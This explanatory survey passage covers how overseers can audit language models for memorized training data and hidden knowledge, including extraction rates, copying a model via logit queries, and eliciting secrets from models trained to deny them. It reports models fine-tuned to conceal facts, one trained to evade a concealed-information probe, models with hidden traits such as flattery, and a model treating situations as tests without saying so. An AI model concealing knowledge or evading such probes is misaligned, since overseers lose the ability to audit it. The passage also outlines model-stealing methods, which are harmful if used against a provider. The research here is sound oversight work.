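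Later articles can also quote older text that the model did see, which makes the test too strict. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000, and removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. They think hidden near-copies also weaken the argument, made by Morris and colleagues among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text they were not trained on.

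### Passages that no sampling budget could reach

Cooper and colleagues also applied the comparison to whole books. They paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after its training cutoff. For example, they compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets* from 2025. They removed the newer books' quotations from older sources, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a new Hunger Games novel. They then set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token ending in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

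| Book in the training data | Threshold for Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the book above it | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10^-24 | Almost none | – |

A probability of 10^-21 can be evidence of memorization because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. Since 0.38^50 is about 10^-21, the model gives the right token a probability of about 38 percent at a typical step in a passage at this threshold. Passages covering more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded this threshold, but no 50-token ending in *The Secret of Secrets* did.

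Recovering such a passage by sampling is infeasible. If q is 10^-21, a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once requires about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take 3 × 10^18 seconds, or 95 billion years, nearly seven times the age of the universe, as Cooper and colleagues say. If q is 10^-27, it would take a million times longer.

These thresholds have no guaranteed false positive rate, because each comes from a single newer book whose passages overlap heavily. Two books by the same author can also differ in how predictable they are. Still, most of the memorized text stays above the threshold even if the threshold is raised 100,000-fold. The method also found almost no memorized text in *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data too, so it evidently doesn't class every older book as memorized.

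An overseer with a more realistic budget would recover much less. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the example Cooper and colleagues use, an overseer could reliably recover 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent when allowing up to five token changes per passage. The overseer would probably recover nothing from the remaining 56 percent of the book that is above the threshold, and might wrongly conclude that the model had not stored it.

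Beam search is an alternative to random sampling that keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them all. A version that returns 800 answers takes about as much compute as 20 random samples. It recovered 10.4 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8 percent of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. But beam search needs the model's token probabilities, so an overseer who receives only text can't use it.

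Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a passage is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. The model may have trained on the passage without memorizing it, or memorized it without being likely to produce it in response to that prompt. A likelihood query can measure how probable the passage is after one particular prompt, but a low probability doesn't rule out that the model stores the passage in some other way. Lemley and Cooper (2026) make the same point for copyright law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, arguing that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it or prove that it is there.

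### How often training text comes out

So far the overseer has known which passage to look for. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models produce any training text. They used three open models whose complete training data is public, so they could search all of it for matches. The table shows how often an answer of up to 256 tokens contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover four combinations of model and dataset.

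| Prompt | One answer | At least one of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | – |

The formula for repeated attempts doesn't work on these averages. If every training document had the same 9.0 to 13.6 percent chance per answer, ten answers would produce a match for 61 to 77 percent of the documents. The actual figure is at most 36 percent, because some prompts often lead to training text while most rarely do. An overseer with a fixed budget may therefore find more training text by trying new prompts than by repeating old ones.

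Much of the recovered text is of little interest to an overseer. Without a prompt, the models mostly produced software licenses, code and other boilerplate. Even when the prompt was the start of a training document, only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of answers continued with that document's next 50 tokens, and most of the matches came from other documents. All three models are base models, which have not been further trained as chat assistants. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the rates to chat models, which could reproduce training text more or less often.

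Personal data needs a more specific search. Maricato took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia 6.9B, each containing an email address or phone number, and prompted the model with the text just before that address or number. With 32 sampled answers per document, the model produced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6 percent). This figure excludes addresses and numbers that the model also produced when prompted with text from an unrelated document. Without this exclusion, the rate for email addresses would have been 26.7 percent instead of 21.3 percent.

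By the formula, 32 attempts have a 95 percent chance of finding an address only if its q is at least 9 percent. An address with a q of 1 percent would appear in only 28 percent of such searches, so the model probably stored more of the 500 addresses than Maricato found. The recovery rate was 36 percent when the preceding text was code or similar material and 12 percent when it was ordinary prose.

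Averages can hide these cases. In the same study, sampling added no significant information about whether a typical document was in the training data, beyond what a classifier could infer from the document's words. That fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that membership tests fail on average texts in large training sets. But the model still produced details of 83 people or organizations, even though the average result was close to chance.

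### Repetition in the training data

Text that appears many times in the training data is much easier to extract. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that extraction rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without duplicates.

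Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied the number of copies directly. They fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They prompted each model with the text that came before each address or number. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B produced at least half of those that had appeared 10 times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies. VaultGemma 1B, which its developers had originally trained with differential privacy, didn't reach it even at 50 copies.

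An overseer therefore can't infer from the number of copies alone how many queries a text will take. Maricato found that leaked addresses and numbers did not measurably decrease when developers removed duplicate documents before training, perhaps because an email address can appear in many otherwise different documents. The training method also matters. According to *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open models, the developers left selected tokens out of the training objective so that the models would not learn long passages word for word. They had planted Project Gutenberg books in the data, and the models' ability to reproduce them stayed at baseline however often the text was repeated. This test measured only similarity in wording, so the models may still have learned the books' content.

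### Querying only where the signal is

An overseer who receives only text can still test whether a whole dataset was in the training data, without getting the model to reproduce any of it. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses single tokens. The model predicts the next token at a chosen position in a document twice, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset added.

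The extracts tend to help when the model has not seen the document, because they show it the usual vocabulary and style, but they tend to spoil predictions that were already right when the model has memorized the document. In one patent text from the training data of a small Pythia model, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a patent text from 2025, which the model had never seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

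Most positions reveal nothing, because the extra text doesn't change whether the prediction is right. Suppose a fraction ρ (rho) of the positions carries a signal. An overseer who picks positions at random has to try 1/ρ of them, on average, to find one that does. Collecting m informative positions therefore takes about

**m / ρ positions when choosing blindly, compared with m when choosing perfectly**

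Lau and colleagues found that ρ was about 0.1, so blind querying should take about 9.5 times as many queries as choosing the informative positions perfectly. In their experiments it took at least 8.8 times as many. But nobody can choose perfectly, because finding out which positions are informative requires querying all of them.

The practical method picks tokens that appear in the same order in both the document and the extracts, which takes about a third as many queries as choosing at random. It uses two queries at each of 16 positions in each of 100 documents, or 3,200 queries for a whole dataset. On 11 open models, it separated training datasets from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Other methods that use only text scored between 0.56 and 0.73, and the best method that reads probabilities scored 0.96.

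The unseen datasets were again newer than the training data, so differences in date or subject may have contributed to the result. Lau and colleagues reply that such differences don't easily explain why relevant extracts would make predictions worse. Even so, the result is about a dataset as a whole and doesn't show that the model stored any particular document.

The method worked poorly on commercial models. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models gave similar results for datasets they had probably seen and for datasets from 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1 percent of positions. Lau and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as models improve, because the extracts can correct few errors when a model already predicts nearly every token correctly. The method also requires the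 overseer to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for their newer models.

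## Learning a whole language model from its next-token scores

Likelihood queries only test texts that the overseer already has. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for could instead try to copy the whole model, by learning what probability it gives to every possible text, and then study the copy. The closest result to Dinur and Nissim's theorem for language models is about this kind of copying. It uses *logit queries*, in which the overseer supplies a text and gets back the model's score for every token that could come next. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that a limited number of these queries is enough to copy the model if its scores follow a certain pattern.

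### The logit matrix and its rank

The same three researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty, had described the pattern two months earlier in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025). They arrange a model's scores in a *logit matrix*, with one row for each opening text and one column for each continuation. Each entry is the score of the continuation's last token, given everything before it. For the opening "The capital of" and the continuation "France is Paris", the entry is the score of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A token's score is its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. A row that covers every continuation contains all the information needed to generate text after that opening.

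The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which we can calculate all the others, by multiplying each of those rows by some weight and adding the results. This matrix has rank 2:

| Opening | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Continuation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Row C is A + B, and row D is 2A − B. Suppose an overseer knows rows A and B but only the first two entries of row D, which are 2 and −1. The only weights that fit are 2 for A and −1 for B, so the other two entries must be 2×2 − 1 = 3 and 2×1 + 1 = 3. The eight entries in rows A and B and two each from rows C and D, twelve in total, therefore determine all sixteen.

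In general, a matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r is fixed by

**r × (m + n − r) well-chosen entries**

For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of rank 100, this is 100 × 19,900, or 1.99 million entries instead of 100 million. The overseer needs 100 complete rows, which contain a million entries, and the entries in the same 100 columns of each of the other 9,900 rows. The 100 rows must be independent of one another, and so must the 100 columns. If the first two columns in the small example had been identical, they would not have revealed both weights. The saving is greater for larger matrices of the same rank. For a million by million matrix of rank 100, 0.02 percent of the entries are enough.

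### How close real models come to low rank

Golowich and colleagues measured how well a low-rank matrix could approximate the logit matrix of a real model, which does not have exactly low rank. They used five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two OLMo models, a Llama, a Gemma and Mamba, whose architecture differs from the others. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. The largest matrices combined about 10,000 openings with 10,000 continuations. Since each continuation could end in any of roughly 100,000 tokens, a complete matrix would have 10 trillion entries. They kept only the 50 most probable final tokens for each continuation, which left 5 billion entries.

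Their first measure uses *singular values*, which show how much each additional unit of rank improves the best possible approximation. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to

**1 / i^α**

with α slightly above 0.5 for most of the matrices. For OLMo 7B it was 0.536. The value 0.5 is a threshold, because the squared error that remains at rank r is the sum of the squares of all later singular values. If α is above 0.5, that sum stays finite however large the matrix becomes, so a fixed rank is enough for any given relative accuracy. If α is below 0.5, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. For a matrix of all possible texts, that would make the rank astronomically large.

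The second measure compares the approximation's next-token probabilities with the model's. The error again fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and the curve looked much the same for matrices with a sixteenth as many entries. Golowich and colleagues infer that the pattern would continue in far larger matrices. This is plausible but uncertain, because α starts only just above the threshold and, as they note, tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows.

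The pattern seems to come from training. An untrained version of OLMo 1B had an α of only 0.374, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training. A model's architecture limits the rank when every continuation is a single token, but Golowich and colleagues show that it sets no useful limit for longer continuations.

### Predicting a response from unrelated prompts

If one row is a weighted sum of others, an overseer should be able to predict how a model continues a text without giving the model that text. Golowich and colleagues tried this with OLMo 1B and 50 target openings from Wikipedia. They shuffled all the tokens among 40,000 other openings to turn them into nonsense. They then looked for weights that made the nonsense openings' rows add up to the target's row across 10,000 nonsense continuations.

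They used these weights to generate 15 tokens of new text after each target opening. For each token, they appended the tokens generated so far to every nonsense opening, obtained the model's next-token scores, took the weighted sum of those scores, and sampled from the result. Most of the texts clearly used information from the target opening, although some were not natural continuations of it.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), the conference version of the paper, reports the total error over the 15 tokens as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The error was 4.95 for the nonsense prompts, 6.55 for an earlier training checkpoint of the same model, and 17.56 for the finished model when it was given only the last five tokens. It was 14.41 when the weights were fitted only to the scores for the first new token, so using longer continuations greatly reduced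 the error.

The method takes 400 million logit queries to fill in the scores for 40,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and another 600,000 to generate 15 tokens. To find the weights, the researchers also had to query the target opening followed by each continuation. They expect, but have not tested, that an overseer could find the weights on a different model instead, because openings that are related in one trained model tend to be related in the same way in others.

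### Learning a model of exactly low rank

Reading a model's output is not always enough to learn the model, even when its rank is very low. Suppose a model writes 1,000 random bits and then a final bit that shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. The final bit is wrong 10 percent of the time. An opening affects the final bit only through whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the secret positions, so the matrix has at most two different rows and its rank is at most 2. Yet cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find the secret positions from samples.

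The problem is easy with logit queries, because 1,001 of them are enough to find every secret position. The overseer first supplies 1,000 zeros and notes the scores for the final bit. It then supplies 1,000 more texts, each with a single 1 in a different place. The scores swap exactly when the 1 is in a secret position.

For any model whose rank is exactly d, Golowich and colleagues give a general method. It learns texts of up to T tokens as follows:

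1. For each length below T, start with one opening of that length and an empty continuation.
2. Sample many more openings from the model. Also extend the openings already in the set by one token at the end, and the continuations by one token at the front.
3. Query the scores for all of these. If any of them raise the rank of the matrix, add one opening and one continuation that raise it by one.
4. Repeat until nothing raises the rank at any length. This takes at most d × T rounds, because the rank can't exceed d at any of the T lengths.
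5. Use the scores to work out how each possible next token changes the weights on the chosen openings. These rules are the copy.

The number of queries is polynomial in d, T, the vocabulary size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the copy and the original give to any set of texts. If ε is 0.1, these probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantee holds on average over the method's random choices.

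The method can miss rare texts because it can't test openings that never appear in its samples. With d = 100, T = 20 and ε = 0.1, it samples about 7,900 openings of each length in every round. Even when it succeeds, the openings it fails to cover can make up 0.25 percent of the model's output at each length.

### The theorem for approximately low rank

That method doesn't work on a real model because almost every new opening raises the rank a little, so the search would not stop at a low rank. Golowich and colleagues therefore replaced the rank test with a test of predictions in their December paper.

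The new algorithm keeps a set of continuations for each position in the text. It samples openings from the model and picks a few whose scores on those continuations can be combined to give the scores of nearly all the others. It then samples new texts and uses a linear program to write each one's scores as a weighted sum of the chosen openings' scores. The program keeps every weight between −2 and 2 and solves for all positions together, since errors could otherwise multiply with each token.

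Next, the algorithm checks whether the weights also predict the scores on continuations outside the set. If a prediction is too far off, the algorithm adds that continuation to the set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the set did not cover. In a space of d dimensions, there can be only about d failures per position, up to logarithmic factors, so the process ends. Once all the checks pass, the stored scores and the linear program can generate text without the original model.

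To state the theorem, let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T the length of the texts. The conditions are:

- **Low rank on average.** For every point at which a text can be split into an opening and a continuation, some matrix of rank d differs from the model's scores by at most e on average. The average is over openings and continuations that come independently from the model's own output, with the last token of each replaced by a random one.
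- **Bounded factors.** That matrix describes every opening and every continuation by a list of d numbers. It gets each entry by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The squares of the numbers in any list sum to at most B².
- **Exact scores.** The overseer gets the exact scores of all next tokens after any text. Errors of up to e change the result only by constant factors.
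- **Small enough error.** The permitted distance ε must be at least of the order of (T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴ · e)^(1/9), apart from factors that are logarithmic in the quantities involved, including B and 1/δ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm produces a copy whose total variation distance from the model is at most ε. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of logit queries is

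**T¹³ · d⁴ · V⁴ / ε⁴**

and the running time is polynomial in that number.

For texts of 20 tokens, rank 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 8 × 10^48 queries. The calculation in the proof supports V instead of V⁴, which lowers this to 8 × 10^33, still far beyond any query budget. Both figures are upper limits, so a practical method could need far fewer. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A copy of rank 4,000 produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

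The fourth condition is a more serious obstacle. Even if we ignore T and V, the average error e has to be below d^−9.5, which is 10^−19 at rank d = 100. In measurements on OLMo 2 1B, the error fell only in proportion to d^−0.1, so halving it requires a rank 1,024 times as high. Raising the rank doesn't help meet the condition, because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the actual error. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this model. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d.

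### When the interface withholds scores

Developers have a reason to withhold full scores, which reveal part of the model. A language model calculates the scores by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, its final layer. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the lists of scores from any number of prompts form a matrix of rank at most 4,096. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes how attackers use this rank to find the size of the hidden state, as a step toward recovering the final layer.

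If a model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 prompts are in principle enough to see the rank of the matrix of next-token scores stop rising. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the model's final layer has 537 million parameters, which an attacker can recover up to a change of coordinates. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that researchers extracted the final layer of commercial models for less than $20. This layer only converts hidden states into scores, so on its own it probably reveals little about the training data.

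The number of queries needed to get a full list of scores depends on what the interface returns. Some interfaces give only the probability of the top token but let users raise the score of any token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains how to find another token's probability by searching for the smallest increase that puts it on top. Each query halves the range of possible values, so 14 queries narrow a range of 16 to less than 0.001. A full list for 131,072 tokens would take about 1.8 million queries, compared with one if the interface returned the whole list.

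If the interface returns only sampled tokens, the overseer can estimate the scores from how often each token appears. Golowich and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed grows with e^(2λ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and λ is the largest score, ignoring its sign. With λ = 10, this factor is about 485 million. If the interface allows it, the overseer can avoid this exponential growth by raising the temperature setting, which makes the probabilities more even. Nobody knows whether an efficient method exists for ordinary samples.

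Developers can also restrict or distort the answers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the tokens, without any probabilities, is enough to recover the final layer approximately. Showing only a few top tokens prevents this. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes altering the scores slightly so that attackers can't determine the rank. Either defense would also hinder an overseer who wanted to copy the model.

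### Copying behavior and recovering data

An accurate copy would still be useful because the overseer could query it without limit, and the developer could neither see the questions nor change the model partway through the audit. For a copy of rank 100, the state after any opening is only 100 numbers, and Golowich and colleagues suggest looking for recognizable concepts in them. But with 100,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the rules for updating that state consist of 20 billion unlabeled numbers. The overseer would still have to find out what the copy knows, using the same methods as for the original.

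The copy reproduces what a model makes up as well as what it knows. One target opening in the experiment with OLMo 1B was about KSTQ, a radio station in Oklahoma. The continuation from the weighted sum of ordinary Wikipedia openings named KFBL Radio as the owner, while the one from the sum of nonsense openings named Quad Cities Radio. Neither continuation shows whether the name came from the training data. And if a model outputs only what the questioner would believe, as a human simulator does, a perfect copy will do the same.

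The guarantee is weakest for rare texts, which matter most in a privacy audit. Suppose a model produces someone's phone number 90 percent of the time after one particular sentence, but only one in a million of its texts contains that sentence. If a copy always gives a wrong number there, the error adds at most one in a million to the total variation distance, so the copy can still easily meet a limit of 0.1. The secret positions in the earlier example were recoverable because each affected the last bit of about half the texts, whereas a memorized record may affect almost no texts.

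Even a perfect copy of a model would not identify its training data, because different data can produce similar behavior. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives an example that uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The researchers started from a public dataset of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Using four likelihood queries per pair, they measured how much an instruction, such as one designed to elicit flattery, increased a model's preference for the better answer. They then trained other models, without the instruction, on the pairs with the largest increases. Those models became more flattering than models trained on random pairs. The training data contained only a selection of ordinary pairs, so an overseer who noticed the flattery and searched the data for an instruction to flatter would not find one.

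## Finding a fact that a model has been trained to deny

To measure how often an overseer finds hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned open models to use a piece of information and to deny having it when someone asks. They built three kinds:

- The secret-word models give hints about a single word, such as "gold", but never state it. The word doesn't appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
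- The secret-instruction model receives an ordinary question together with a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction without revealing it.
- The gender models come in a female and a male version, each trained on 500 answers that suit users of that gender. When a user asks how much iron they need, the female version's training data give 18 milligrams a day and the male version's give 8. When a user asks "What is my gender?", both versions reply that they can't tell.

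Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft, they left out this chat for the word and gender models, whose hidden states carried such a strong trace of the secret that methods for reading them looked unrealistically good.

### One answer and one guess

The auditor was a language model smaller than the one it audited. It was told what kind of secret to look for, but in each trial it received only one question and its answer. It made one guess at the word or the gender, or five guesses at the instruction. Each set of trials covered 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for the word and the gender, and 1,600 for the instruction.

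In some trials the auditor also received the results of an elicitation method. Text-only methods send text to the model and read what it writes. The strongest of these have the model continue a text someone else started, instead of answering a question as an assistant. Other methods read the model's hidden states and report the most prominent words or concepts in them.

The table shows how often the auditor guessed correctly. For the instruction, it shows the average similarity between the best guess and the real instruction (higher is better). "Best" means the most successful method for that secret.

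| What the auditor saw | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a direct question | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Same reply, plus the best hidden-state method | 4% | 52 | 87% |
| Same reply, plus the best text-only method | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| Reply to an ordinary question | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| Same reply, plus the best hidden-state method | 85% | 49 | 85% |

With direct questions, the same text-only method beat every method that read hidden states for all three secrets. The best hidden-state method varied by secret, and one that found the gender 87 percent of the time found the word only 1.4 percent of the time. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret a model holds could therefore easily choose the wrong hidden-state method.

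The choice of question mattered as much as the auditor's level of access. Hidden states revealed the word in 85 percent of trials when the model was giving hints, but in only 4 percent when someone had demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the word, so the word is often absent from its hidden states during a refusal. An auditor who read only the text of a hint recovered the word ten times as often as one who read the hidden states behind a refusal.

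These secrets may be easier to find than real ones. Each came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that information a model learns during ordinary training could be spread more widely through its hidden states. They also concede that a person might have found the secrets through a longer conversation, without any special method.

### When every error points the same way

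With noisy counts, more queries help because the errors have a limit or differ from one query to the next. A refusal is a different kind of error. Suppose an overseer thinks that a gender model is equally likely to be the female or the male version. Each answer multiplies the odds by

**chance of this answer from the female version / chance of this answer from the male version**

If both versions refuse equally often and in the same words, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million refusals don't change the odds. If a refusal were 10 percent more likely from one version, 31 refusals in a row would move even odds to 19 to 1, or 95 percent certainty. One answer obtained with the best text-only method moves even odds to about 42 to 1, because the auditor is right 97.65 percent of the time with that method.

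A model that consistently named the wrong gender would be worse than one that refused, since each answer would make the overseer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The decoding method of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar works only if less than 23.9 percent of the answers are false, but every direct answer may be false when a model has learned to deny a fact.

Repeating direct questions doesn't solve the problem either. The auditor guessed the secret word in 1.1 percent of the trials with direct questions. If the trials were independent, 271 of them would give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct guess, but they would also produce about 268 wrong ones. Unlike a publisher looking for passages from its own novel, an overseer who doesn't know the secret can't recognize the right answer when it appears.

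Indirect questions can work much better. Dwork and Yekhanin's attack on a single bit similarly never sends the query that the overseer cares about. To check that the gender models had learned the gender, Cywiński and colleagues used 400 questions with two possible answers, such as which range of iron intake the user needs. The models did about as well as an unmodified model whose prompt stated the gender, so the answer to one of these questions would usually have revealed it. But an overseer has to suspect that gender is involved before it can write such a question. Ordinary chat questions, for which gender rarely mattered, left the auditor at 52 percent.

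### Comparing the true item with decoys

Forensic examiners have a method for suspects who deny everything. They show the suspect a true detail of the crime, such as the stolen watch, among similar items that have nothing to do with it, and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. An innocent person has no reason to respond more strongly to any of them. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this concealed-information test to hidden states:

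1. Take some multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, record the hidden state at the last token of every option.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right option. The average of these differences over all the questions is the *recognition direction*.
3. For a new question, give each option a score by multiplying its hidden state by the recognition direction, number by number, and adding up the products. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognizes.
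4. Compare that option with the model's actual answer.

For example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the recognition direction was (2, −1). Options with hidden states (1, 1), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 0) would score 1, −2, 5 and 2, so the model recognizes the third. If it answers with the second, the gap is 5 − (−2) = 7, which suggests concealment. If it answers with the third, the gap is zero.

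For the new question, the overseer needs a list of candidate answers that includes the right one, but doesn't need to know which one it is. The method also needs few examples. With ten known questions, it picked out the hidden answer 82 percent of the time on Gemma 2 9B, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000.

Dingeto mostly used exam questions with four options, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The table compares questions whose answers a model was withholding or had lost with questions it had never been able to answer.

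| Case | Right option recognized | Same test on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with instructions to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 9B after training to answer wrongly | 85% | 30% |
| Two models that other researchers had modified to withhold answers | 90% and 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39% | 35% |

The eight models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Before unlearning, Gemma recognized 85 percent of the right options. When Dingeto used it to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell to 34 percent in that subject, 68 percent in biology and 51 percent in chemistry.

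An overseer who knows the true items can combine several questions. Suppose a regulator takes ten facts about people in a dataset and writes three decoys for each. At the rates for the model trained to answer wrongly, the test picks the true item 85 percent of the time if the model is hiding the fact and 30 percent if it never had it. If the regulator flags a model when the test picks at least seven of the ten true items, the binomial formula gives a 95 percent chance of flagging a model that hides all ten facts and a 1 percent chance of flagging one that knows none of them. This assumes that the ten results are independent and that rates from exam questions carry over to personal data, which nobody has tested.

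Judging a single answer is harder. Dingeto used the gap in step 4 to separate wrong answers that hid knowledge from wrong answers that came from ignorance. On the model trained to answer wrongly, the gap gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the best combination of clues from the model's behavior. On the two models from other researchers, the gap scored 0.89 and 0.85, but behavioral clues did about as well because those models gave their false answers with little confidence. Combining the gap with behavioral clues raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.90. The gap method also needs a copy of the model from before it was trained to hide things, which an outside auditor may not have.

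The test works only on models not trained to evade it. Dingeto trained a model to evade it, and measured recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, even though the model could still answer 71 percent of the questions correctly when given its trigger. Dingeto also retracts an earlier finding that a fixed recognition direction withstood this attack. A low reading can therefore mean that the model never learned the fact, that unlearning removed it, or that training disguised it. Other researchers have recovered some of the lost knowledge after successful unlearning by training the model a little further.

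### Asking questions about hidden states

The concealed-information test needs a list of candidates, and an overseer may not know what to put on it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer open questions in words about a model's hidden states. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. The overseer runs the original model on some text, records its hidden states and feeds them into the oracle in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?"

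The training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive, and predict the words just before or after a passage. None of the examples included hidden states from a model with a secret.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracles recovered the secret word 21 percent of the time from the hidden states behind a reply to a direct question, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier hidden-state method. On the secret instruction, they scored 59, compared with 52 for the best earlier hidden-state method and 97 for a text-only method. The oracles also beat the earlier hidden-state methods on gender.

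In a second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes, such as a favorite food. They then gave each model's oracle hidden states from a text that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three open models got about 14 percent of the attributes right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. When asked directly, however, the open models answered more than 80 percent correctly. So for a fact that a model isn't hiding, an ordinary question can be far more reliable than an oracle.

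Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. On the secret word, an overseer would always get a definite answer, but it would be wrong four times out of five. An oracle is also a language model, so a plausible answer may be its own inference from the text rather than something the original model had worked out.

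*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that doesn't need a question. It consists of two models trained together. One describes a hidden state in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. The rebuilding fails if the description leaves out too much, so training pushes the first model to include more. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the hidden states indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test, although Claude didn't mention this in its text.

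Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that overseers who read only a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect hidden states directly.

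### How many answers an auditor needs

Cywiński and colleagues' auditor saw one answer at a time. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, varied the number of answers from 1 to 50. They used 14 models from AuditBench, a collection in which each model has a known hidden trait, such as flattering the user or slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. AuditBench's developers also trained the models not to admit the trait.

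The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a random selection of each model's answers to questions like "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" Without a list of possible traits, it had to describe the hidden trait or conclude that there was none. Another model, given the correct answer, then graded the description, and a rough match or better counted as a success.

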